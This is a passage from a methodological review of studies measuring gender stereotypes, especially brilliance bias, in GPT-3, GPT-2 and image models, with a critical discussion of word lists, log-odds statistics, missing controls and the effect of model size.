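All of these results depend on word lists, most of which came from an earlier study of amateur fiction. In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) took the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives from 1.8 billion words of stories on the website Wattpad. They built the whole lexicon for $630 by paying online workers to judge how closely each word related to categories such as "strong", "weak" and "beautiful". Three people rated each word, and it went on a category's list if a majority considered it related.

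The word lists are broader than their labels. The appearance score includes a "sexual" category containing "kiss" and "flirt", so a character who kisses someone gains points for appearance. In the power score, "rich" and "royal" count as dominant, while "sick" and "tired" count as weak. The appearance result therefore covers romance as well as looks, and the power result covers money and health as well as authority.

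On Wattpad, the "beautiful" category leaned slightly toward men, with odds of 1.06, and the "sexual" category leaned more clearly toward them, with odds of 1.22. Writers used the word "beautiful" more for women, but they often described men as "hot" or "dreamy". The same kind of list gave the opposite result on the novels and on GPT-3. This means that the appearance lexicon does not automatically favor women, and it suggests that the result depends on the kind of fiction.

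Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, showed how much the choice of words can affect results. They took several lists of female words from published studies and measured how closely each was associated with unpleasantness in book reviews. The results were similar across lists in reviews of romances but differed widely in reviews of history and biography. Antoniak and Mimno also warn that lists compiled by paid workers can contain popular stereotypes. One of their examples is a list for ugliness that includes "fat" and "chubby".

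The results of the axis method also depend on the words chosen for its ends. When An and colleagues tested an axis from "bad" to "good", it placed a random positive word above a random negative one 92.4% of the time. An axis from "evil" to "happy" did so only 67.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Axes made from the extreme words in two ready-made lexicons reached 77.8% and 67.5%. Lucy and Bamman also took the ends of their power axis from ready-made lists, and they did not repeat the analysis with other lists. Their axis has more than a hundred words at each end, so it does not depend on any single word, and the power gap they found agrees with older research on films and fiction. The gap would still be more convincing if a second set of words had also produced it.

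### Steering the model with verbs

If GPT-3 describes women as less powerful, a user might try to correct this with a prompt in which the woman does something powerful. Lucy and Bamman tested this idea by looking separately at prompts with cognitive verbs and prompts with high-power verbs. The cognitive verbs, such as "interpret" and "critique", came from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. The high-power verbs came from a lexicon that other researchers had compiled to study characters in films.

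Prompts with cognitive verbs led to characters with higher intellect scores. The researchers excluded the prompt's words from the scoring, so the verb itself did not raise the score. High-power verbs had no comparable effect on power. Even when the prompt contained a high-power verb, characters who were not male had less power on average than male characters did across all prompts. The researchers conclude that the traditional difference in power may be hard to override, and that doing so may require more targeted prompts.

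The study selected sentences from the novels that already contained such a verb. It did not change the verb in a sentence and observe how the story changed, although its use of the word "steer" suggests this. A sentence in which somebody interprets something may well come from a scene in a university, and the scene could raise the intellect score regardless of the verb. To isolate the verb's effect, the study would have needed to run the same sentence with "interpreted" and with, say, "noticed".

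Another possible explanation for the failure with power is that the film lexicon and the power score measure different things. The lexicon rates a verb by the power it gives its subject over someone or something else, whereas the score reflects strength, wealth, health and courage. The prompts might have changed the first without much effect on the second.

### Did gender shape the story, or the story the gender?

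Lucy and Bamman infer from the matched stories that GPT-3 "has internally linked stereotypical contexts to gender". The evidence supports this, but not the stronger claim that making a character a woman causes GPT-3 to write a different story, because the model itself determined the character's gender as it wrote.

If the first pronoun in a story comes early, it can influence nearly everything that follows. But if it comes after two paragraphs about a battle, the battle makes "he" more likely, so the content influences the character's gender.

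A made-up case shows that this alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that, before any pronoun appears, GPT-3 turns a certain sentence into a war story half the time and a family story the other half. It then uses "he" for the lead in 70% of the war stories and 40% of the family stories, and "she" in the rest. War stories will make up 63.6% of the stories with a male lead and 33.3% of those with a female lead, a gap of about 30 percentage points, although the lead's gender had no influence on the plot. Matching stories by prompt would not remove the gap, since all these stories have the same prompt.

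Both cases involve a stereotype, but the direction matters to people who use the model. If gender shapes the plot, a writer who asks for a story about a woman will get less about war and more about family. If the plot shapes the gender, that writer may get as much about war as anyone else, and the bias will affect only people who don't specify a character's gender. The same distinction separates P(words | gender) from P(gender | words) in a simple audit with Emma and Noah.

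The published example supports the view that gender came first. In the two stories about Douloti, the pronoun is the second word of one continuation and the third word of the other, so there was almost no plot to influence it. Many stories probably start this way, because a sentence that names a character is often followed by one that begins with "he" or "she". But this is only one pair, which the researchers chose as an illustration. They could have tested which came first by comparing the text before the first pronoun in each pair. If that text already differed between the stories that later turned to war and those that later turned to family, the plot must have come first in at least some of them.

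They knew of this limitation and recommended that later studies use causal inference and more carefully designed prompts to separate the factors that influence a story. The most direct way is to set the gender in the prompt. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) did this with models that answer questions about everyday social situations. Its templates have separate slots for names and pronouns, so it can distinguish a name's direct effect from its effect through "he" or "she". For stories, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 newer models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son and still found differences. The plot could not have determined the gender because the researchers set it in advance, but it was the listener's gender and not necessarily the lead's.

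### What word counts miss

A story can convey a stereotype without using any word that appears in a lexicon. For example, if a man guides a woman into a parking space without being asked, the reader may infer that she cannot park, even though the story never describes her that way. A few months after the Berkeley study, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this kind of implication in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*. This Huang is not the one who studied GPT-3.5. The team further trained GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, on 98,161 very short stories about everyday life, then gave it titles and had it write 9,796 stories of about 37 tokens each.

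The researchers treated the most frequently mentioned character in each story as the lead and used pronouns to determine that character's gender. They counted 2,078 stories with female leads and 3,619 with male leads. Most of the rest were in the first person. Female characters made up 36% of these leads, compared with 42% in stories that people had written for the same titles.

Next they replaced all the characters with neutral labels, so that "Tina made spaghetti for her boyfriend" became "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA". They fed the sentences to COMeT, a model that produces plausible inferences about an event. From the spaghetti sentence, it inferred that the protagonist is friendly and wants to feed someone, and that the other person is grateful. The researchers scored the inferred traits for appearance, intellect and power, much as Lucy and Bamman had scored the words of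 the text.

This time men scored higher on intellect, both in GPT-2's stories and in those written by people. Women scored higher on appearance, and the gap was wider in GPT-2's stories than in the human stories it had learned from. Women's inferred motives more often involved family, the body or sex, while men's more often involved money, leisure, power or risk. The human stories, however, showed no link between risk and gender.

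The opposite results on intellect are hard to reconcile because the two studies used different models, examined stories of different lengths and types, and differed in whether they measured stated or implied traits. Stories may state a woman's intellect but imply a man's, or everyday stories may differ from literary novels. Neither study applied both methods to the same stories, so their results can't show which explanation, if either, is right.

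Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the lead's gender from the inferences alone. It was right 68.15% of the time, which they consider significant evidence of implicit bias. They do not report the gender mix of the test stories, but 63.5% of the leads were male. If the test stories had the same mix, always predicting "male" would be right 63.5% of the time, and the inferences would add less than five percentage points. A simpler classifier, which used only the words of single anonymized sentences, scored 57%. Since that is worse than always predicting "male", the researchers may have balanced the numbers of women and men for that test. If they did the same for the main test, the baseline is 50% and 68.15% is a moderately strong signal.

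COMeT's inferences may also reflect its own stereotypes. It never saw the characters' genders, but it could have learned stereotypes about the activities that stories give to women and men, and Huang and colleagues say that this needs investigation. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) found such overgeneralizations in two large databases of "common sense" that researchers use for this kind of inference, one of which links "lawyer" to "dishonest".

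Neither method follows the plot. Fast and colleagues give the example of an independent woman who dies after leading a rebellion. Her death means something different from the death of a submissive and beautiful woman, but a program that reads one sentence at a time records only that a female character died.

Neither study checked its scores against people's judgments. Muthukumarana and colleagues did so for their bedtime stories. Three readers compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed with one another. The correlation between their judgments and the word counts for the same pairs was 0.67 for warmth toward others. It was 0.25 for agency, meaning how far a character acts and takes charge, 0.12 for emphasis on family, and 0.04 for ability and problem-solving, the quality closest to intellect. With so few pairs, none of these last three correlations is distinguishable from zero.

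## The 2022 study of stories about brilliant women and men

*Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (2022), by Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues at Santa Clara University in California, compared the words that two versions of the model used for brilliant women and brilliant men, and concluded that both versions have a substantial brilliance bias. The researchers chose each character's gender in advance and made every character exceptionally intelligent, whereas Lucy and Bamman took their prompts from ordinary scenes in novels and let GPT-3 decide the gender. The work began as an undergraduate thesis of the same name by Troske, Gonzalez and Lawson (2022), which also presented a tool to counter the bias.

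### Four traits and twenty names

The researchers took the four traits, "brilliant", "genius", "super smart" and "brainiac", from the sorting tests by Storage and colleagues. Since davinci only continues text, its prompts were statements such as "Chloe is super smart". The prompts for text-davinci-002, which the paper calls InstructGPT, were instructions such as "Write a story about a woman who is a genius". Each model produced 800 texts per trait, half about women and half about men, for a total of 3,200. The researchers left the prompts out of the analysis to avoid counting the same sentence hundreds of times.

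Names worked better than pronouns in prompts for davinci. Completions of prompts that began with "She" tended to drift off topic. One started with a top researcher and turned into a conversation about a woman obsessed with a tablet from Noah's Ark.

The researchers chose the names from a survey of how people perceive 383 first names popular in the United States. They divided the names into five groups by the age people associated with them, from 12–17 up to 45–54. From each group they took the most and least competent-sounding name for each gender, which gave 20 names, including Emma, Brittney, Peggy and Elizabeth for women and Noah, Dustin, Larry and Arthur for men. They also screened out names that GPT-3 often gave to the other gender. A name stayed on the list if no more than three completions in the sample they checked used the wrong gender for at least 75% of their pronouns. For each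 trait, davinci then completed the prompt 40 times with each name.

This procedure covers a range of ages and makes it harder to pick names that suit the hypothesis. The women's and men's names may still differ in perceived competence, because the most competent-sounding female name in a group may rate below the male one. The published results also pool all the names. Separate results for each name would have shown how much stories about men with different names differ from each other, and the gap between women and men should be larger than that.

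Stating the gender in the prompt removes the main doubt about the 2021 study, in which the plot might have determined the character's gender. For text-davinci-002, the two prompts for each trait differ only in the word "woman" or "man", so any consistent difference between the stories must come from that word. But this model was given only eight prompts, each 400 times. If it has a stock plot for "a man who is a genius", the same few phrases will recur in hundreds of stories. The paper does not give the temperature, which would indicate how varied the stories were likely to be.

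### Two stories about a genius

The best-known result is a pair of stories by text-davinci-002 in which a man's genius is central to the plot and a woman's has no effect on it. In the first story, the woman can do anything she puts her mind to. She is also very beautiful, every man who sees her wants to be with her, and the story turns to her search for true love. In the second, the man can solve any problem. He is a talented inventor whose creations make people's lives easier, and his one flaw is arrogance.

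The examples from davinci are milder. Marcia is smart, kind and good at helping others, and the narrator has asked her for advice about marriage. Noah is a big thinker who learns everything quickly and constantly asks questions.

*Can AI Be Sexist?*, Santa Clara University's article announcing the study, claims that there were thousands of examples just like the genius pair. The paper gives no count to support this, though it would be easy to count how many stories about women and about men mention looks or romance. None of the words that Shihadeh and colleagues discuss for text-davinci-002 concerns either subject, so the pair may not be typical.

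Another example, at the start of the paper, uses the prompts "Emma is a world-leading professor" and "Nicholas is a world-leading ...". Emma's story includes a remark that gloating is unbecoming of a lady. The second story is about someone called Arthur, not Nicholas, who is an astrophysicist at Cambridge and president of the Royal Astronomical Society. The difference is striking, but "world-leading professor" is not one of the four traits in the study.

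### The log-odds ratio with a prior

For the main analysis, the researchers used scripts that Lucy and three colleagues wrote to study American history textbooks. As in the 2021 study, a grammar program collects the adjectives and verbs attached to each person. The scripts then sort the people into groups, including women, men, and people whose gender the text does not mark, such as a "farmer" or a "volunteer".

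This procedure appears to sort words by the person they describe rather than by the prompt. In a story about a woman where every man who sees the beautiful genius wants to be with her, "sees" and "wants" would count as words about men. The paper does not mention any step that limits the analysis to the main character.

The scripts compare two groups with a measure that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, developed to find the words that distinguish the sides in a political conflict. It is a log-odds ratio with a prior, which means that the researcher adds a small imaginary count to every word before comparing the groups. An online guide, *Weighted log odds ratio*, gives the formula in this form:

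δ = log [ (y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) ] − log [ (y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α) ]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the groups' total word counts, α is the imaginary count for this word, and α₀ is the sum of the imaginary counts for all words. The prior usually comes from a larger body of text, so a common word gets a larger imaginary count than a rare one.

A second step divides δ by its standard error, approximately √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)). The resulting z-score is large only if the difference is big compared with what chance would produce. The usual threshold for significance at the 95% level is a z-score above 1.96 or below –1.96, according to *Distinguishing words*, a page in the documentation for the text-analysis program topica.

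Suppose the stories about Noah and the stories about Emma each contain 20,000 words. "Invented" appears 12 times for Noah and 3 times for Emma, while "tinkering" appears once for Noah and never for Emma. The prior adds 1,000 imaginary words to each set, divided in proportion to how often each real word appears in the combined 40,000. "Invented" then gets an imaginary count of 0.375 in each set, and "tinkering" gets 0.025.

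| Word | Noah | Emma | Log-odds ratio (δ) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "invented" | 12 | 3 | 1.30 | 2.1 |
| "tinkering" | 1 | 0 | 3.71 | 0.6 |

The log-odds ratio is much larger for "tinkering" than for "invented", but it depends on a single occurrence, and its z-score is far below the threshold. The z-score for "invented" meets the threshold. If Emma were the first group and Noah the second, the numbers in the last two columns would change only in sign.

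### The words for women and men

In the stories by text-davinci-002, the 15 words most strongly associated with men include "created", "invented", "invent", "inventing", "developed" and "tinkering". The only form of "invent" on the list for women is "invents", which ranks 21st. The top 30 for men also include "won" and "aced", while the top 30 for women include "learning", "graduated", "striving" and "encountering". Shihadeh and colleagues conclude that the model associates men with invention and success, and women with learning and effort.

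The lists for davinci focus less on invention. "Wins" and "won" are in the top 30 for men but not for women, and "developed" and "building" are also on the men's list. The women's list includes "loves", "loved", "cares", "wears" and "works". Lower down, "overcome" scores higher for women than for men, and the researchers infer that the model portrays men as naturally able and women as having to work for what they achieve. That portrayal would closely fit the psychological theory, which contrasts talent with hard work.

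Some later evidence is similar. Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) generated 160 college application essays with two newer OpenAI models, o1 and 4o. When the prompt mentioned a marginalized gender identity, the essays were more often about overcoming bias in society or contributing to the applicant's own community. But an applicant who overcomes prejudice is not necessarily less talented, and counting words can't distinguish a story about overcoming an obstacle from one about making up for a lack of ability.

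The table gives scores from the 2022 paper for words that the paper quotes for both genders. A higher score means a stronger association with that gender.

| Model | Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | "decided" | 0.055 | 4.273 |
| text-davinci-002 | "smarter" | –0.873 | 1.335 |
| text-davinci-002 | "smart" | –1.720 | 0.107 |
| text-davinci-002 | "brilliant" | –0.905 | 0.167 |
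| text-davinci-002 | "hesitated" | 1.239 | –0.771 |
| text-davinci-002 | "smartest" | –5.976 | –6.216 |
| davinci | "knows" | 2.271 | 2.780 |
| davinci | "smart" | –0.793 | 0.526 |
| davinci | "successful" | –0.839 | 0.541 |
| davinci | "overcome" | 0.741 | –0.620 |
| davinci | "decided" | 0.699 | 0.651 |

Several results do not fit the pattern. In davinci's stories, "designed" is associated with women, with a score of 1.766, higher than the 1.341 for men's "developed" and "building". Designing something is as much an achievement as developing it. "Decided", which the researchers treat as a sign of assertiveness in text-davinci-002, leans very slightly toward women in davinci. In text-davinci-002, "outsmart", "outsmarted" and "outsmarting" all have positive scores for women, and outsmarting someone means using intelligence to win. The researchers report these exceptions but give them little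 weight in their conclusions.

A researcher choosing from hundreds of words can easily find some that fit a hypothesis. A stronger test would set a list of achievement words in advance, including "design", "build", "solve", "discover" and "outsmart" along with "invent" and "win", and count all their forms together. This would also replace many tiny counts with one larger count.

### What the scores are compared with

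The scores can't be direct comparisons of women with men, because "smartest" scores strongly negative for both genders and "knows" scores positive for both. In a direct comparison, each word's two scores would be mirror images, like those for Noah and Emma in the made-up example. The scripts must have compared each gender with something else, perhaps all the other people in the stories, but the paper does not specify what.

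If the comparison included people of unmarked gender, the odd result for "smartest" would make sense. In a sentence like "She was the smartest person in the world", the grammar program attaches "smartest" to "person", which has no gender. The word would then score very low for both women and men, even if every story used it to describe the main character. The scores for "smart" and "brilliant" could have the same problem to a lesser extent.

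The paper calls its scores log-odds ratios, but they are probably z-scores. In davinci's stories, the highest score for men is 6.411, for "’s". If this were a log-odds ratio, the odds of "’s" would be about 600 times higher for men than for the comparison group, which is hard to believe for such a common form. A z-score of that size would mean only that the difference is clear.

If the scores are z-scores, most of the differences that Shihadeh and colleagues discuss are too small to be significant. The paper reports no significance test for any word. Two independent z-scores would have to differ by about 2.8 (1.96 times the square root of 2) to pass the usual threshold. Among the words with a quoted score for each gender, only "decided" in text-davinci-002 has a gap that large. The gap is 1.4 for "overcome" in davinci and 1.1 for "brilliant" in text-davinci-002. This test is rough because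 the two scores may not be independent, but a direct comparison of women with men would settle the question. According to the paper, the stories and raw results are in a public repository, so the comparison would not require access to the withdrawn models.

Some of these words were probably very rare. In davinci's stories, "mistaken" and "relies" have identical scores, 0.790 for women and –0.358 for men. In text-davinci-002's, "hesitates" and "outsmarting" both score 0.715 for women. Such exact matches are unlikely unless the words have the same small counts, perhaps only one or two. The documentation of *fightin_words*, a program that calculates the same measure, compares two short sentences, and the three words that appear once in the second and never in the first all score about 0.69 in favor of the second. The settings may differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a single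 occurrence can produce a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

The top of each list is more reliable than the words farther down. "Decided" is fourth on the men's list for text-davinci-002 with a score of 4.273, so the three words above it score at least as high. Chance could easily put one form of "invent" near the top, but it is unlikely to explain three forms, along with "created", "developed" and "tinkering". The association between men and invention in this model is therefore the study's best-supported result about words, though the association could still come largely from a stock plot that the model used for a few of its eight prompts.

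Some words are also ambiguous. The researchers interpret "’s" as a possessive and conclude that davinci describes men as owning and having things. But the program was collecting verbs, and "’s" is a verb when it is short for "is" or "has". In the sample story about Noah, "he's" appears five times and always means "he is". A high score for "’s" may show only that davinci wrote about men in a more conversational style.

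Another difficulty is repetition. In the story about Noah, davinci writes "Noah is super smart, he's a big thinker" twice in a short passage. Removing the prompt from the analysis does not remove this repeated text, which can raise a word's count without adding any new description. Similarly, text-davinci-002 begins its stories by restating that the character is a genius. A higher score for "brilliant" may partly measure how often the story repeats the prompt.

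### The six lexicon scores

The researchers also scored the adjectives and verbs with six existing lexicons. Three of them apply to verbs:

- Power is the authority that the subject of a verb has over its object. "She commanded him" gives the woman power, and "she begged him" gives it to the man.
- Agency is how far a person controls their own life.
- Sentiment is the writer's attitude toward the subject.

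The other three scores apply to adjectives. Valence is how pleasant a word is, arousal is how much energy it conveys, and dominance is how much influence it suggests. Most scores run from –1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. For sentiment, anything between –0.25 and 0.25 counts as neutral.

In both models, men scored higher on power, agency, dominance, valence and arousal, and women scored higher on sentiment. The gap was largest for power in one model and for dominance in the other. Shihadeh and colleagues interpret men's higher power, agency and dominance scores as evidence that the models assign more leadership to men, and their higher valence and arousal scores as evidence that the models describe men more positively. They call the differences significant but, as with the words, report no statistical test.

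The results on valence and sentiment are in tension, since both scales run from negative to positive. They may measure different things. An adjective such as "successful" raises valence because the word itself is pleasant. Sentiment reflects whom the writer seems to support, which can include someone who is struggling. The paper mentions an earlier study of news reports about the #MeToo movement, in which journalists wrote sympathetically about women but portrayed men as more powerful. A story about a woman who strives and overcomes obstacles could show the same pattern.

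These scores may have little to do with brilliance. The verbs behind the power, agency and dominance results include "have", "do" and "know", which are among the most common in English. The adjectives behind the valence and arousal results include "brilliant" and "intelligent", so stories could score higher just for repeating the trait in the prompt.

The power result is still useful because it agrees with Lucy and Bamman's 2021 study of davinci, which scored power with different word lists and a different method. But none of that study's main comparisons was limited to brilliant characters, so the agreement suggests that women have less power in GPT-3's stories generally.

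### The missing control

Every prompt in the study describes a brilliant person, so the study can't separate brilliance bias from a general gender gap. That would require a second pair of prompts, about a woman and a man who are not described as brilliant, such as neighbors. Suppose achievement words appear 30 times per 10,000 words in stories about male geniuses and 18 times in stories about female geniuses. The table shows three invented results for the neighbors, each of which would lead to a different interpretation of that gap.

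| Stories about | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a genius | 30 | 18 | 12 | 1.67 |
| a neighbor, result A | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2.50 |
| a neighbor, result B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| a neighbor, result C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |

With result A, the gap is as wide for neighbors as for geniuses, so it is a general gender gap. With result B, the gap appears only when the character is brilliant, which is the pattern that brilliance bias should produce. The quantity that matters is the difference between the two gaps:

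(genius men − genius women) − (neighbor men − neighbor women)

This is 0 for result A and 12 for result B.

Result C is harder to interpret. The difference grows from 2 to 12, which looks like brilliance bias, but men get 1.67 times as many achievement words as women in both cases. The model may write more about achievement when the character is a genius while keeping the same proportions. A log-odds ratio, which measures proportions, would be about 0.51 for both pairs and so would show no brilliance bias. A researcher should therefore choose between differences and ratios before seeing the results.

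A different kind of praise would be a better control than "neighbor." If "Emma is funny" and "Noah is funny" produced the same gap as the genius prompts, praise of any kind might be causing it. The Santa Clara researchers took their four words for brilliance from the sorting tests but left out the tests' comparison traits.

*Gender Bias and CC* (Shihadeh, 2023), a short paper on gender bias in computational creativity, later recommended that researchers test whether a model assumes that a person is a man by default before they test for a specific bias such as brilliance bias. That advice concerns a model that chooses the person's gender, whereas the 2022 prompts state it, but the same principle applies.

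Without the control, Shihadeh and colleagues can support the claim that GPT-3 wrote differently about brilliant women and brilliant men, at least regarding invention, but not that it treated brilliance as a male trait. Testing that directly would require the reversed prompt, "The genius was a".

### Intellect in 2021 and achievement in 2022

The two studies of davinci seem to disagree about intellect. Lucy and Bamman found that female characters usually had the highest intellect scores, though the difference was not significant in the matched stories. A year later, Shihadeh and colleagues reported that the same model described men as "smart" and "successful" more than it did women.

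The two studies may not disagree. The scores for "smart" in davinci's stories were 0.526 for men and –0.793 for women, a gap that chance could easily produce. If chance explains the gap, neither study found a reliable difference in how often davinci called women and men intelligent.

But even if the later result is sound, both results can be true, because describing a character as intelligent is different from showing the character achieve something. Suppose Emma studies hard, reads widely and graduates in one story, and Noah builds a machine and wins a prize in another. A score based on how similar each character's verbs and adjectives are to words like "intellectual" would probably be at least as high for Emma as for Noah. A count of inventions and victories would be much higher for Noah. Both measures would be accurate, and a reader would probably think that Noah had done more with his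 mind.

The words in the 2022 study only partly fit this explanation. Two of the words for women, "learning" and "graduated", suggest intellect without an unusual achievement, but they come from text-davinci-002, which the 2021 study did not test. The words for women in davinci's stories, such as "loves" and "cares", have little to do with intellect. Huang, Brahman and colleagues' study of GPT-2 offers some indirect support, since men scored higher on intellect when the researchers scored what the events implied about a character.

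The prompts may also explain part of the difference. In the 2021 stories, a character could be anyone, so davinci could easily make one gender more intellectual than the other. The 2022 prompt stated that every character was brilliant, so a gender difference would be more likely to appear in what the characters did with their ability. Researchers could test which explanation is right by running both measures on both sets of stories, but neither group did this.

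### Brilliance in image models

In later studies, the Santa Clara researchers tested models that generate images from text prompts. A prompt such as "genius" doesn't specify the person's gender, so the gender in the image comes from the model, as it does with the reversed prompt.

In *Gender Bias and CC*, Shihadeh summarizes a 2023 study by the group that tested Dall-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Craiyon. The images showed geniuses as men more often than as women. Women more often had objects around their heads, and Shihadeh suggests that the models may have added these to show that a woman was thinking. This is speculative, since the objects could also come from an illustration style common in pictures of women. The word "brilliant" led to makeup, jewels and smiles more often in images of women than of men. Shihadeh points out that the word can also mean shining or full of light, so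 sparkling jewels might reflect that meaning.

Ackerman's public account of this research is more sweeping. The April 2025 essay *AI and the Pink Elephant in the Room* states that the "genius" prompts produced image after image of men "with few exceptions". Shihadeh's doctoral thesis, *Brilliance Bias in Generative AI* (2026), reports that the models differed, with men predominating particularly in Midjourney and Dall-E.

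The missing control matters for images too. Craiyon was more likely to show a man when the prompt was "person" than when it was "genius person". Someone who had tested only "genius person" might have mistaken a general male default for a stereotype about genius.

Other research has found a similar male default in image models, even for jobs with no reputation for brilliance. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images, and in 57.6% of those for jobs that women have historically done. For occupations with a nearly even gender split in the United States, including scientist and cleaner, women's share of the images was 26 to 47 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Newer versions were not reliably better, and the widely used SDXL was more skewed than both an older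 and a newer version. A preliminary comparison found less bias in OpenAI's GPT-image-1 for four of five occupations. If a model overrepresents men even among cleaners, a high share of men in its images of geniuses is only weak evidence that it associates genius in particular with men. The evidence would be stronger if adding "genius" to a neutral prompt raised the share of men.

The 2026 thesis by Shihadeh combines three studies. One is the image research, and another repeats the case from the GPT-3 stories and concludes that the models portray men as having greater achievements and more leadership. The thesis calls these language models "pioneering", but OpenAI had withdrawn them two years earlier.

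The third study gave Midjourney a picture of a woman and the name of an occupation, such as "Professor", and examined how the model altered her face. Midjourney consistently made women's features more masculine for jobs that people associate with high intellectual ability. This design comes closer to isolating the effect of brilliance, because the starting picture can stay the same while the job changes. If "professor" makes a woman's face more masculine and "cashier" does not, a general male default cannot explain the difference. However, professors also differ from cashiers in authority, age and pay. Comparing occupations of similar status, such as physicist and judge, would help to separate brilliance from prestige.

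## Whether the results depend on model size, prompt wording or method

Each audit of GPT-3 tested one or two versions of the model with one set of prompts and one way of analyzing the output, so a larger model, a reworded prompt or a different method might have led to another conclusion. Most of the evidence on whether these choices matter comes from tests about occupations rather than brilliance, and much of it is from models other than GPT-3.

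### Size and the pronoun test

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, the largest of which was davinci, with 175 billion parameters. The 2020 GPT-3 paper compared them on Winogender, a set of sentences that each contain a person with an occupation, a second person and a pronoun. In one sentence, an advisor meets an advisee because "she" wanted advice about job applications, and the model has to decide whom "she" refers to. Each sentence also has versions with "he" and "they". The context determines the answer, so changing the pronoun should not affect the model's choice.

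The largest GPT-3 model correctly identified whom a pronoun referred to 64.17% of the time, more often than any smaller version. Guessing would give 50%. When the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the largest model was right for 81.7% of sentences with female pronouns and 76.7% of those with male pronouns. On these sentences, the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 60% for both, and all the smaller ones did better with male pronouns. OpenAI took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are less prone to errors caused by stereotypes.

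The evidence is weak because the difference amounts to only six sentences. Winogender has 720 sentences, and in 120 of them a female pronoun refers to the person with the occupation. If OpenAI used all 720, the model got 98 of these 120 right, compared with 92 of the male versions. The high scores also apparently reflect a tendency to choose the occupation whatever the sentence was about. For the overall accuracy to be only 64%, the model must have been right on roughly half of the sentences in which the pronoun referred to the other person, assuming that "they" gave similar results.

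DeepMind, Google's AI lab, ran the same test on Gopher, a family of models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports accuracy of 53% for the smallest model, between 55% and 59% for the next four, with no steady rise, and 71% for the largest. Like GPT-3, the largest model did slightly better with female pronouns than with male ones. But models of every size were considerably less accurate on sentences whose correct answer went against the gender mix of the occupation. A model can therefore do well with female pronouns overall and still make more mistakes when a woman has a job that mostly men do.

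Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, examined those mistakes more closely in two sizes of RoBERTa, three of DeBERTa and three of T5. These models, from Facebook, Microsoft and Google, fill in missing words. All are far smaller than GPT-3, with at most about 3 billion parameters. Larger versions were more accurate on Winogender and changed their answer less often when only the pronoun's gender changed.

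The errors that remained were more often stereotypical. Suppose a model correctly links "he" to an engineer but, when "she" replaces "he" in the same sentence, links it to the client. Tal and colleagues count this as a stereotypical error, and the reverse as an anti-stereotypical one. The table gives each kind as a share of all the model's errors.

| Model | Stereotypical, smallest version | Stereotypical, largest version | Anti-stereotypical, smallest version | Anti-stereotypical, largest version |
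|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 17% | 41% | 3% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 11% | 21% | 6% | 1% |
| T5 | 9% | 16% | 7% | 1% |

A rising share does not necessarily mean more stereotypical errors, because the total number of errors was falling. If the smallest DeBERTa made 100 errors, 17 of them were stereotypical, and the largest would have to make at least 42 errors to have more than 17 stereotypical ones. The number of stereotypical errors matters more to someone who uses the model, while their share is more useful for understanding why it fails. As the model's reading improves, errors caused by plain misreading disappear faster than those caused by stereotypes.

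Tal and colleagues also gave RoBERTa and T5 the prompt "___ worked as a/an [occupation]" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". They used Kurita and colleagues' method to correct for a general preference for one pronoun. (A software problem prevented them from testing DeBERTa.) In both families, larger models leaned more, on average, toward the gender that holds most of the US jobs in an occupation. Larger models may be more stereotyped, or they may have learned more about the workforce. The score does not show which is true, because it does not compare the size of a model's lean with the share of women in each occupation.

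The opposite trends make sense because only the Winogender sentences have a correct answer, which a model with good reading comprehension can find without relying on a stereotype. Nothing in "___ worked as an engineer" indicates the person's gender. The same is true of "The genius was a", so better comprehension would not protect against brilliance bias.

### The occupation test on larger models

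Developers of larger models have since adopted OpenAI's occupation test as a standard check. It compares how likely male and female words are after "The {occupation} was a". Microsoft and Nvidia ran it on Megatron-Turing, which has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. The occupation bias score was –0.77, meaning that male words were on average 2.2 times as likely as female ones, compared with 3.0 times for GPT-3. DeepMind did not publish this score for Gopher, but its other figures imply a score of –0.31. Of 76 occupations, 26 leaned female by an average of 0.52 and 50 leaned male by an average of 0.74.

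| Model | Parameters | Occupations tested | Share leaning male | Occupation bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion | 388 | 83% | –1.11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 76 | 66% | –0.31 |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 323 | 78% | –0.77 |

The mid-sized model has the weakest gender lean, but the models' developers used different training text, lists of occupations and sets of gendered words, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Megatron-Turing's developers warned against comparing it directly with GPT-3.

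Comparing the six sizes of Gopher is more informative because DeepMind tested them all with the same occupations and gendered words. Its researchers averaged how strongly each occupation leaned toward either gender, so that female-leaning and male-leaning jobs would not cancel each other out. They found no consistent relationship between model size and bias.

The occupations that leaned most heavily male in Gopher included carpenter, sheriff, tailor and technician, while scientist, chemist and doctor were close to even. If an association between men and brilliance explained these results, "scientist" should have leaned more male than "tailor".

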